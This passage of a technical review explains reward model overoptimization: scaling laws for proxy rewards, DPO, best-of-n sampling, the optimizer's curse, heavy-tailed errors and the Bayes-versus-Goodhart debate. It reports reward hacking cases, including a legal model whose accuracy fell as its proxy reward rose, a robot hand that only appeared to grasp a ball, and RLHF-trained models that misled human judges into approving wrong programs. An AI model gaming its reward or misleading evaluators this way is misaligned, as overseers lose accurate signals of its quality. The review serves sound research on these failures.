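Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. Their gold model is a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and their proxies are Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them to make up to 300,000 comparisons. They then gave each proxy 8,192 new responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward it reached at any n.

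This peak grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation across ten dataset sizes, compared with 80.3 percent for √M and 57.1 percent for M. A line in log M explained 99.0 percent, too small a difference to distinguish it from √(log M), and fitted very slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. For the two larger proxies, √(log M) fitted significantly better than log M when the labels had no noise. The pattern also held when the researchers replaced best-of-n with idealized reinforcement learning, which reweights the sampled responses by the exponential of their proxy reward.

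The theory behind the rule treats optimization as a search for a lucky draw. Each possible response has an independent gold reward, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. The starting policy chooses without knowing the rewards. A policy that has M comparisons to learn from, and may move at most K nats away from the starting policy, can then gain no more than

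σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

One of the proof's two bounds on the gain comes from the KL budget, K. A standard inequality limits the gain to K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t, and minimizing over t gives σ√(2K). A policy with a budget of 2 nats can therefore gain at most two standard deviations, however much information it has.

The other bound comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other response, so the expected reward of any other response is just the average. Even with the exact reward of every response in the data, the policy could do no better than pick the best of about 2pM draws from a normal distribution. The expected maximum of N such draws is at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. The extra 1 in the formula accounts for the option of choosing an average response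 instead.

If p is 0.001 and M is 300,000, about 600 of the responses in the data suit a given prompt, and the ceiling is 3.58σ. Doubling the data to 600,000 comparisons raises the ceiling by only about 5 percent, to 3.77σ. Doubling the ceiling would take about 65 trillion comparisons.

The formula also suggests how far to optimize. With 300,000 comparisons, the two bounds are equal at K = 6.4 nats, or about n = 1,600 in best-of-n sampling. Stopping at 3 nats sets a ceiling of 2.45σ, which more comparisons won't raise.

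Aouad and colleagues also proved that some policy comes within a constant factor of this rate. Their construction uses the posterior mean reward as the proxy. In their model, that proxy is right on average about any policy that uses the same data, so gold reward levels off and never falls. The theory therefore explains the height of the peak but not a decline after it.

The experiment is stronger evidence for the formula than for the theory. In the theory, the rewards of different responses are independent, so comparisons provide no information about responses they don't include. The experiment used only new prompts and responses for testing, so every gain came from generalization. The theory therefore leaves out what a kernel or a pretrained network contributes.

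The experiment also increased the number of prompts, comparisons and training steps together. Each prompt had 300 comparisons, and each training step used 600. The smallest dataset, with two prompts, therefore allowed one training step, and the largest, with 1,000 prompts, allowed 500. Some of the improvement may come from the variety of prompts, and more comparisons of the same prompts might help less.

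### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Some methods train the policy directly on comparisons. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO). It takes the earlier formula for the best policy π, given a starting policy π₀ and a KL penalty of strength β, and solves it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + a constant for each prompt

The constant cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so an engineer can put this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and train the policy directly. The policy's probabilities then act as an implicit reward model.

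In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall with DPO and two of its variants, IPO and SLiC. They trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven strengths of KL penalty. In place of a gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset. The smallest model got worse almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. When the penalty was weak, the largest models often performed best after only a quarter of a pass through the data.

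Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Their best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The results therefore confirm the shape of the curve but don't show which formula is right.

Rafailov and colleagues also measured how much of the implicit reward summary length explained. Length explained more of it in smaller models and in models that stayed closer to their starting point. They suggest that models with limited capacity rely more on simple features. Correcting for length in the training objective did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse, so length was not the only feature the models exploited.

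Training on comparisons alone can go wrong because it may not limit how often the policy writes outputs that nobody has judged. Suppose one person prefers summary A to summary B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has judged summary C. If the starting policy writes A and B equally often, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the trained policy also writes them equally often. A policy that writes A and B 50 percent of the time each therefore has the same loss as one that writes C 98 percent of the time and A and B 1 percent each.

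### Overoptimization at inference time

Best-of-n sampling leaves the language model unchanged and optimizes only the choice among its responses. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares it with two alternatives. Soft best-of-n draws n responses and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λr), where r is the proxy reward. A small λ makes the choice almost uniform, and a large one makes it close to best-of-n. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, which closely approximates the optimal policy under a KL penalty.

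In one test, the researchers took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the proxy wrong only for the highest-scoring ones, so that among these a higher proxy reward meant a lower true reward. Even when this affected only the top 5 percent, soft best-of-n with the best λ earned about 10 percent more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. With 50 samples, there is a 92 percent chance of drawing at least one response from the top 5 percent, and best-of-n then always picks from that group, so its choice can depend on a wrong ranking even when the proxy is right about 95 percent of responses.

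They also followed Gao and colleagues' protocol, training proxy reward models with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs. Many of the runs showed overoptimization. When a proxy disagreed with the gold model throughout, the best policy was the original, unoptimized one.

Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, for any bounded, non-negative true reward, the expected true reward under best-of-n changes direction at most once as n increases. If so, an engineer could reliably find the best n by increasing it until the true reward starts to fall. But the theorem is too general as stated. Suppose the true reward of a response at proxy percentile u (from 0 to 1) is u − u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰. The expected true reward then changes direction twice, with values of 0.55 at n = 3, 0.45 at n = 30 and 0.92 at n = 1,000. The conclusion does hold for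 best-of-n if the true reward, plotted against the proxy percentile, changes direction at most once.

HedgeTune calculates the best n or λ from a sample of responses that have both proxy and true scores. The sample can be collected just once, but the true scores have to come from a source the engineer trusts.

### A gold model is still a reward model

The protocol measures how far a proxy departs from the labels of another network, the gold model, but not how far those labels depart from what people want. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. In the riddle above, for example, the gold model scored the description of a pothole higher than the correct answer, "A sponge".

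The gap is harder to see when the two models are closely related. Both of Gao and colleagues' reward models used the GPT-3 architecture. If the gold model and the proxy inherit the same values from pretraining, as reward models built on the same family (Llama or Gemma) did, an optimizer can exploit their shared error while both scores rise.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) give an example of how much can depend on the gold model. They trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on Reddit votes for short stories and used it as the gold standard for smaller judges. Some of the smaller judges wrote out their reasoning before choosing a story, and the others answered directly. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed test set. But when they used both kinds to train story-writing policies, the direct judges led to a higher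 peak gold rating in seven of eight matched settings. The average gap was 126 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 67 percent of head-to-head comparisons.

The gold model was also a direct judge, and all the models came from the Qwen3 family. When Raychev and colleagues had a different, much larger Qwen3 model compare the best stories, it chose those from the direct judges in only 42 of 80 cases, close to chance. Stories with high gold ratings could also have obvious faults. In one setting, 94 percent of the stories from a model trained with the help of a direct judge began with the same line.

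Accuracy on a fixed test set was a poor guide to how a judge performed during optimization, a result that depends less on the gold model. One reasoning judge produced a better policy after 250 training steps, when it was 79.2 percent accurate, than after 300 steps, when it was 82.3 percent accurate. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a more relevant measurement, taken every 50 optimization steps, of how often the proxy and the gold model agree on pairs of the policy's own responses.

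Several methods provide a more independent standard. One variant in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* splits a preference dataset in half and trains one reward model for optimization and another for testing, though both models still learn any bias that the annotators share. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a panel of three leading models from different companies and counts a response as meeting a criterion only if all three agree that it does. The panel members matched human graders in medicine and science about as well as such graders match one another, but the paper describes the panel as a stronger reference, not ground truth.

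For questions with known answers, accuracy can replace the gold model. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a model trained for legal reasoning. Between training steps 15 and 45, its proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50 to 33 percent. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions was 43 percentage points lower than before training. The answers had become 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. In image generation, people can sometimes see the failure. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) shows a reward that kept rising while the images became badly oversaturated after about 160 steps.

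These cases make it unlikely that overoptimization is an artefact of using one network to judge another. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* also describes the pattern as consistent across training methods and model sizes. The exact position of a peak is much less certain because it depends on the gold model.

### Checks with human judges

A rough calculation shows why few researchers repeat these experiments with people. In the illustrative curve, the gold reward falls from 1.25 at the peak to 1.16 at n = 60,000. If these were rewards in a Bradley–Terry model, people would prefer the response from the peak 52.2 percent of the time. Researchers would need about 2,100 judgements for that rate to be two standard errors above 50 percent, and that would compare only two points on one curve.

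Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, avoided much of this cost by using existing datasets in which several people had rated each text. They gave more weight to texts with high proxy scores and calculated how the average human rating changed. For small amounts of optimization, they proved that the gain is approximately

A√KL + B·KL

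This has the same form as Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula, with A in place of α and B in place of −β. Choi and colleagues estimated both coefficients from 30 percent of the texts and predicted the gain on the rest. On one set of summaries, the average gain at a KL divergence of 0.10 was 0.215 rating points, and the predictions were off by 0.017 on average, compared with 0.031 without the B term.

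This is good evidence that human ratings follow the early part of the curve, but it doesn't extend to the peak. The researchers checked the formula only up to a KL divergence of 0.10 nats, while best-of-2 sampling reaches 0.19. They also reweighted existing texts instead of generating new ones. When they did train a language model, the gain, measured with another reward model, was about half of what reweighting would have achieved at the same KL divergence.

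Other recent human checks are small. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls dense human feedback throughout training infeasible. Two authors instead checked an automated judge at 24 evaluation steps, and their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a 0-to-1 scale. For *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026), one author compared images for 30 prompts. Such small checks can expose a badly wrong judge, but they can't locate the point where quality peaks. Rafailov and colleagues cite AlpacaFarm, an older project, as a user study of overoptimization.

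Human approval can also be a misleading standard. In the experiments in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), people judged whether a model's answers were correct, before and after reinforcement learning. On programming tasks, approval rose by 14.3 percentage points, while the share of correct programs barely changed. The judges' error rate rose from 31.3 to 45.7 percent because they accepted more incorrect programs. If these judges had supplied the gold rewards in an experiment, the gold reward curve would have kept rising.

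## Working out what a fall in true reward says about the prior

A falling gold curve shows that the reward model ranked some responses too high, but not why. The problem may be the prior, the observation model, or the way the engineer turned the posterior into scores. To tell these causes apart, the engineer needs to know what the curve would look like if all three were right.

### The curve when the beliefs are right

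Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that, even when every estimate is unbiased, the option with the highest estimate is worth less than its estimate on average, because the choice favours options with positive errors. If three options are all worth zero and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With 30 options, it averages about 2 (*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*).

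The overestimate is smaller when the options' true values differ. It is 0.54 when they are one standard deviation apart, and the best option is chosen 73 percent of the time. It falls to 0.07 when they are three standard deviations apart. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's correction (2007), which replaced their original figure of 0.22 for the one-deviation case.

Their remedy is to put a prior on the true values and rank the options by posterior mean. Suppose the true values of three options are independent normal draws with mean 0 and variance 1, and each estimate adds independent normal noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimates then have a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of three standard normal draws averages 0.85, so the highest estimate averages 1.41 × 0.85 = 1.20. The true values account for half the variance of the estimates, so each option's posterior mean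 is half its estimate. The chosen option therefore has an average posterior mean of 0.60, which matches its average true value. An agent that wrongly assumes a prior variance of 4 multiplies the estimates by four fifths and expects 0.96 on average.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the general formula for normal values and noise:

average overestimate = (1 − h²) σ κ

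Here σ is the standard deviation of the estimates, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ is the expected maximum of one standard normal draw per option. In the example, this is ½ × 1.41 × 0.85 = 0.60.

The option with the highest posterior mean does not, on average, turn out worse than that mean. To see why, let mᵢ be the expected true value of option i given all the data. The data alone determine which option has the highest mᵢ, so learning that an option won adds no information, and its expected true value is still mᵢ. Raw estimates lack this property because they are right on average for a given true value, but not for given data, which is what the engineer has.

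Searching more options can't lower the expected true reward either. The expected true reward equals the highest mᵢ in the set, which adding options can only raise or leave unchanged, so the gold curve may flatten but doesn't fall on average.

Predicted reward can exceed true reward without true reward falling. As the statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the curse is an overly optimistic estimate, not a bad decision. The agent with the wrong prior variance overestimates its reward, but it scales every estimate by the same factor, so it still picks the same option and earns the same 0.60. True reward falls only if the errors change the ranking near the top.

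The guarantee is also an average over reward functions drawn from the prior, while a typical experiment uses one gold model. Suppose the reward is θ times the length of a response, and the posterior for θ is normal with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 1. Longer responses are then the right choice, but θ has a 42 percent chance of being negative, in which case the gold curve falls from the start. Averaging over thousands of prompts doesn't help, because they all share the same θ. One falling curve is therefore weak evidence of wrong beliefs. Falls with many unrelated gold models, and on questions with known answers, are much stronger evidence.

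Measurement noise can also cause small falls. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good, and each measured gold reward has an independent standard error of 0.05. The highest measurement then exceeds the last one by 0.09 on average, which looks like a peak followed by a decline. Scoring the apparent peak again on new prompts removes the bias that comes from picking the highest measurement.

### Scores that ignore their own uncertainty

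If neither luck nor noise explains the fall, the engineer may have used a point estimate where the theory requires a posterior mean. This is harmless when all the scores are equally uncertain, which is rare.

Suppose true rewards have mean 0 and variance 1. The noise in the score has variance 0.25 for the 99 percent of responses that resemble the training data, and variance 15 for the 1 percent that are unfamiliar. A response that scores 3 then has an average true reward of 2.2, while one that scores 6 has an average of only 0.4, because almost every score that high belongs to an unfamiliar response. As an optimizer finds higher scores, the true reward first rises and then falls, even though the noise for each kind of response is normally distributed with mean zero.

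A posterior mean corrects this by multiplying familiar scores by 0.8 and unfamiliar ones by 1/16. The familiar response's score drops from 3 to 2.4 and the unfamiliar one's from 6 to about 0.4, so the familiar response now ranks higher.

The *AISC team report* (2023), from the research programme AI Safety Camp, found the same pattern when the error's standard deviation was drawn at random for each option. The expected true value was highest at moderate scores and fell back to the prior mean at very high scores.

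### Wrong weights on the right features

A prior can include the true reward function and still favour a rival. The resulting errors lower true reward when the optimizer has to trade one good thing against another. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* explains the fall geometrically, and a case with two features illustrates the idea. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.)

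Suppose an answer devotes a share a of its limited space to accuracy, a share s to style and the rest to filler. The true reward is 2a + s, but the reward model swaps the weights and calculates a + 2s. An optimizer starts from pure filler and follows the steepest increase in this proxy, so it adds two units of style for each unit of accuracy. Both rewards rise until the filler is gone, when a is ⅓, s is ⅔ and the true reward is 1.33. After that, the proxy can rise only if style replaces accuracy, so the true reward falls, reaching 1 when the answer is all style.

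More comparisons can correct the weights if they pair a more accurate answer with one that has more style. Comparisons in which the better answer has more of both add little, as was true when the longer answer was always on topic.

The penalties that keep a flexible model from overfitting are another source of wrong weights. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, proved that such penalties can create arbitrarily large false gains even when the model class contains the truth and the data come from a randomized experiment. The penalties pull estimates towards zero in regions where data are scarce, which hardly affects accuracy on the original data but matters once the optimizer moves into those regions.

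### A reward the model can't represent

More data can't correct the model if the model class omits the true function. Bastani and colleagues give an example in which an outcome depends on a dose between 0 and 1. In one version, the outcome rises in a straight line from 0 to a maximum of 1 at a dose of 0.9, then drops to 0 at a dose of 1. The analyst has unlimited data on evenly spread doses but fits a straight line through the origin.

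The best such line has a slope of 0.95 and a mean squared error of only 0.03. An optimizer that follows it chooses a dose of 1, where the line predicts an outcome of 0.95 but the true outcome is 0. As we raise the highest permitted dose, the true outcome rises to 1 and then falls to 0, while the predicted outcome keeps rising.

A reward model with low average error can still lead to a large fall in true reward after optimization, because its errors can be concentrated where the optimizer ends up. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that a reward model's accuracy alone can fail to predict overoptimization.

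Splitting the data doesn't expose the problem, because with unlimited data, lines fitted to separate halves are identical and make the same false prediction. Testing with a reward model trained on the other half of the comparisons has the same weakness. Bastani and colleagues also simulated the assignment of refugees to cities, using data in which no assignment could do better than a random one. The standard method still produced estimated employment gains of about 60 percent.

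### Labels that mean something else

The observation model can also be wrong, and then the reward model learns the wrong reward from correct data. Suppose adding a joke improves nine answers in ten by 0.1 but lowers the tenth, which is about a bereavement, by 5. Jokes lower the reward by 0.41 on average, but if judges always pick the better version, they pick the one with the joke 90 percent of the time. A Bradley–Terry model that doesn't distinguish the two situations then adds 2.2 to the reward for a joke.

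If the judges chose at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities, small improvements would win only slightly more than half the time. The joke would win 47 percent of comparisons overall, and the model would subtract 0.1 for it. Noise in the judgements carries information about the size of the differences, and error-free labels remove that information. A model that could recognize bereavements would get the signs right with either kind of label, so this failure comes from both a wrong observation model and a limited model class.

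Labels can also differ from what people want. Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand that was trained on human feedback and learned to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. Only another source of labels, such as a sensor on the ball, would reveal the fall in true reward.

### Telling the causes apart

Each cause predicts a different response to a change in the experiment.

| Cause | Change to make | Expected effect on the gold curve |
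|---|---|---|
| One unlucky gold reward | Repeat with unrelated gold models | The average curve stops falling |
| Scores that ignore their uncertainty | Shrink each score according to its own uncertainty | The fall shrinks without new comparisons |
| Wrong prior weights | Add comparisons that separate the rival features, or change the starting model | The peak rises with the data and moves with the starting model |
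| Missing hypothesis | Add a feature or enlarge the class, and keep the data | The fall shrinks, whereas more data of the same kind would leave it in place |
| Wrong observation model | Collect the labels in another way | The peak moves, whereas more of the old labels would leave it or deepen the fall |

For neural networks, the tests separate the possible causes less clearly than the table suggests. A larger network can represent more functions, but it also has different pretrained features and therefore different prior weights. New comparisons of the policy's own responses both correct the prior weights and make unfamiliar responses familiar to the reward model. Shrinkage is a sensible first test because an engineer can apply it to stored responses without retraining the reward model. The amount of shrinkage has to vary between responses, since shrinking every score by the same factor leaves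 the ranking unchanged.

### What the published curves rule out

Gao and colleagues compared their results with the simplest account of overoptimization, in which the proxy is the gold reward plus independent noise. If both are normal and have a mean of zero, then

expected gold reward = proxy reward × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

This is the halving rule from the example with three options. Part of the optimization selects for noise, so the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy reward, but it never falls. Gao and colleagues call this part of the gap regressional and relate it to the α term in their formulas. Since their gold curves did fall, they concluded that either the noise broke these assumptions or something else caused the fall. They mainly attribute it to responses outside the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training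 data but not beyond a certain length.

Making the noise depend on the gold reward is not enough to produce a peak. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied a goal with variance a and an error with variance b whose covariance is c, where the two are jointly normal. When the proxy exceeds a high threshold m, the expected goal is about

m (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

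This keeps rising with m whenever the goal varies more than the error. If the error varies more and is strongly negatively correlated with the goal, the coefficient can be negative, but then the curve falls from the start. The curve can rise and then fall only if the relationship between score and error changes as the score increases, as in the examples with unfamiliar responses and limited space.

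The fall also doesn't require human values that a neural network can't represent, because the gold model that supplied the true reward in these experiments was a neural network with the same architecture as the proxies. The true reward could still have been missing from the proxies' hypothesis space, since the gold model had twice as many parameters as the largest proxy and 2,000 times as many as the smallest. However, Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that true reward holds up equally well when optimizing against proxies with the same validation loss, whatever mix of model size and data produced that loss. If the fall came only from functions that small networks can't represent, extra data couldn't make up for a smaller network.

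The observation model was wrong in these experiments. The proxies' loss assumed Bradley–Terry noise, but the gold model's labels always favoured the response with the higher gold reward, however small the difference. The researchers had also tried random labels but got noisier results. They corrected the scale of the proxy scores afterwards, and scale doesn't affect best-of-n, so a wrong scale can't explain the fall in gold reward under best-of-n. The labels could still have distorted the ranking, as in the example with jokes, but the published curves don't show how much they did.

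*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) comes closest to the shrinkage test. Yu, Wu and Block sampled up to 512 answers per question from a small Llama model and used a reward model to select one. On school mathematics, accuracy peaked at 79.3 percent and then fell to 71.5 percent as the number of answers grew. They then trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on the Llama model's ordinary answers. Its predictions are worse for unusual answers, so they subtracted a multiple of the prediction error from each score. With this penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6 percent and ended at 81.1 percent.

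The reward model and its training data stayed the same, which suggests that ignoring uncertainty caused the fall. But when answers were selected by the penalty alone, without the reward model, accuracy also peaked at 81.3 percent and ended at 80.3 percent. On harder reasoning tasks, where the reward model's accuracy fell from 17.3 to 1.7 percent, the penalty alone peaked at 22.9 percent and ended at 22.1 percent, while the two combined peaked at 18.5 percent and ended at 11.0 percent. The method may therefore help partly because ordinary answers are more often correct, not because it measures the uncertainty of the reward.

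### Errors with heavy tails

The shape of the error distribution matters because optimization favors extreme values. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of a value above x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that if the proxy reward has a heavy tail, a policy can earn arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close, in KL divergence, to the policy it started from.

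Suppose the starting policy produces a response with a proxy reward above t with probability 1/t³, for any t above 1. Responses above 1,000 then occur one time in a billion. A new policy produces them one time in a thousand and otherwise behaves as before. This raises the mean proxy reward by about 1.5, at a KL divergence of only 0.013 nats. If the proxy reward were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the same gain would take 1.5 nats. If the true reward has a light tail, its mean barely changes, because 99.9 percent of the responses still come from the old policy. A KL penalty therefore does not protect against this failure.

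Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the true reward is unbounded, and the error is light-tailed and independent of it, weakening the KL penalty makes the true reward grow without limit.

To find out which case applies, they looked at scores from two public reward models. Starling, a model with 7 billion parameters, gave approximately normally distributed scores to 16,000 responses from a Llama model. Its scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for sequences with extreme scores. The highest-scoring sequence they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but was so improbable that producing it 1 percent of the time would require 13 nats and raise the mean reward by about 0.02. Heavy tails therefore don't seem to explain the observed falls, although a stronger search might find more extreme scores, and Gao and colleagues' models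 might differ.

Kwa and colleagues think a likelier explanation is that the error depends on the true reward. A simple argument supports this when best-of-n pushes the gold reward below its starting level. If the error is independent, a response with a higher true reward always has a better chance of a high score, so best-of-n can't do worse on average than a random response, whatever the error's distribution. The gold reward can then fall from its peak back to its starting level, as it does with independent heavy-tailed errors, but not below it.

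The same argument applies to any policy that only reweights the original responses in favour of higher scores. Independent errors can't easily explain why the legal-reasoning model's accuracy ended far below its starting level, though reinforcement learning can also damage a model in ways unrelated to the reward.

Dependence between the goal and the error can make the outcome much worse. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example of the strong form. The goal is always positive and averages 1. The errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be largest where the goal is smallest. In one version, the average goal is about 0.14 among options with a proxy score above 10 and about 0.003 among those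 above 20, and it approaches zero as the threshold rises.

Checking that a proxy is unbiased wouldn't rule this out. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, true rewards are standard normal. The proxy is exact when the true reward is below −1 or above 1, and otherwise has normal noise with variance 4. Its error averages zero for every true reward. Yet almost every response with a proxy score of 6 has a true reward between −1 and 1, because a true reward of 6 is far rarer than an error large enough to produce that score.

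### Whether a Bayesian mixture beats Goodhart's law

Since correct beliefs prevent the fall, spreading the prior over many reward functions might prevent it too. Stuart Armstrong defended this view, but Abram Demski argued against it in *Does Bayes beat Goodhart?* (2019).

Demski first argues that a weighted average of reward functions that are not quite right is another function that is not quite right. This is literally true for the neutral rule, which optimizes a single function, the posterior mean reward. The average might withstand more optimization before it fails, but Demski sees that as a difference of degree. In the ensemble experiments, averaging helped but left the shared errors in place, which is consistent with this argument.

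The no-disappointment result assumes that the true reward is drawn from the agent's own prior, so it doesn't refute this argument. Demski points out that guarantees for Bayesian learning usually need at least realizability, and that even this is doubtful for an agent much smaller than the world it models. Without realizability, an agent can repeatedly see that its estimates were too high and still not correct them. Demski therefore prefers to require calibration directly, meaning that no simple adjustment would improve the scores. But calibration comes from experience, and an optimizer reaches responses that nobody has experience with.

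Even if the mixture includes the true reward function, the optimizer may choose an option that scores badly on it. Suppose the mixture has two candidate functions that both score options from 0 to 1, and the true one has a weight of 0.4. An option that scores 1 on the false function and 0 on the true one gets a weighted score of 0.60, which beats an option that scores 0.59 on both. A weight above one half on the true function gives some protection. With a weight of 0.6, the chosen option must score at least ⅓ on the true function, provided some available option scores 1 on it.

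Armstrong replied that this worst case assumes a reward that grows roughly in proportion to resources. If losing something essential causes a steep loss, even a small weight on the true function is enough. In the example, if the true function gave the first option −10 instead of 0, the mixture would score it −3.4 and reject it. Demski agreed that such extra assumptions are needed and suggested another, that candidates with substantial weight probably agree about a lot because they have all fitted the same data. It would then be hard to satisfy one while completely failing another.

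Armstrong agreed that the argument needs realizability but proposed to get it by construction. If a defined process turns observations into preferences, then its output is by definition both correct and in the class. Demski doubted that this would be robust, since people don't exactly have a utility function. The proposal also moves the difficulty to the choice of process, and the process has the same role as an observation model. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour and a preference for short programs aren't enough to determine which process to choose.

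In a later post, *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, Armstrong accepted that Goodhart's law remains a problem when the agent's model leaves out a key variable or treats an essential variable as one it can trade away. If the list of variables is complete and correctly sorted, mistakes about how many of them matter do little harm. Armstrong also defends averaging against more cautious rules, such as maximizing the lowest score any candidate gives. An agent following that rule will give up any amount of one good thing for a tiny chance of improving whichever score is lowest. Armstrong argues that someone with a good reason to expect the minimum to work better can build that reason into the mixture. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the mean of an ensemble usually beat the minimum, which fits this view for ordinary optimization.

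One reader objected that an adversary could change the answer, because if an opponent places landmines where they will do the most harm, we should plan for the worst case. Demski had made a related point in favour of quantilization, which chooses at random from, say, the top 1 percent of a trusted set of options. No response then becomes more than 100 times as likely as before, and best-of-100 has the same limit. The experiments provide little evidence about adversaries, because Gao and colleagues considered their policies too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

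The *AISC team report* agrees with Armstrong about ideal beliefs and with Demski about real ones. Any prior that an agent can compute is itself a proxy for the ideal one, so optimizing against it reintroduces the problem one level up. According to the report, Bayesian reasoning should reduce the damage, but adding further levels of uncertainty probably would not help.

Researchers could measure how much of the fall in true reward comes from the prior by using a Gaussian process, because they can write down its prior and draw the true reward from it. Nobody can do this for a pretrained network, so experiments on language models can't answer the question. Researchers could draw several hundred reward functions from a known kernel, generate comparisons from a known likelihood, and optimize against the posterior mean. The average gold curve should then never fall, apart from errors in approximating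 the posterior. They could then introduce the causes in the table one at a time, by changing the kernel, hiding a feature or replacing the random labels with error-free ones, and measure the fall that each produces.
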